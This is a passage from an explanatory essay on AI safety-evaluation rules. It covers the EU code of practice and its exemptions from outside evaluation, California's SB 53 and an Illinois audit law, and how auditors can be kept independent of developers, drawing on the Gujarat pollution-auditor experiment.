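The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code has the most detailed rules on method, including scientific standards for a developer's own tests. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules.

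The exceptions are wide. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. Anthropic made an argument similar to the second exception about Opus 4.8. In both cases the developer first judges whether the exception applies, though the EU's AI Office can question that judgement.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's law is similar. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban would cover an invented test result, but it is much less clear that it would cover a true result chosen because it was the most favorable from five judges. It would not cover ordinary claims about how capable a model is.

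The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework is weak.

### Separating the auditor from the client

Most current proposals for independence rely on disclosure. Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI's protocol for its embedded assessors includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the limits on its work as an essential part of the agreement. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes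 outside audits, has proposed four levels of assurance so that nobody mistakes a short test with limited access for a continuing audit with deep access.

Disclosure helps readers judge how much to discount a result, but the developer still chooses who does the work. The alternative is for someone else to choose and pay the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. Many of those auditors reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In their experiment, published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted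 less.

A regulator could collect fees from AI developers and assign auditors in the same way, but the Gujarat scheme's random assignment and rechecks would be hard to copy. Random assignment needs many qualified auditors, and few organisations can assess the most advanced models. The rechecks worked because a second person could measure the same chimney. A second team could repeat a sample of an AI audit's tests only if it had the same access to the model, its training records and the developer's staff, and the developer currently decides whether to grant that access.
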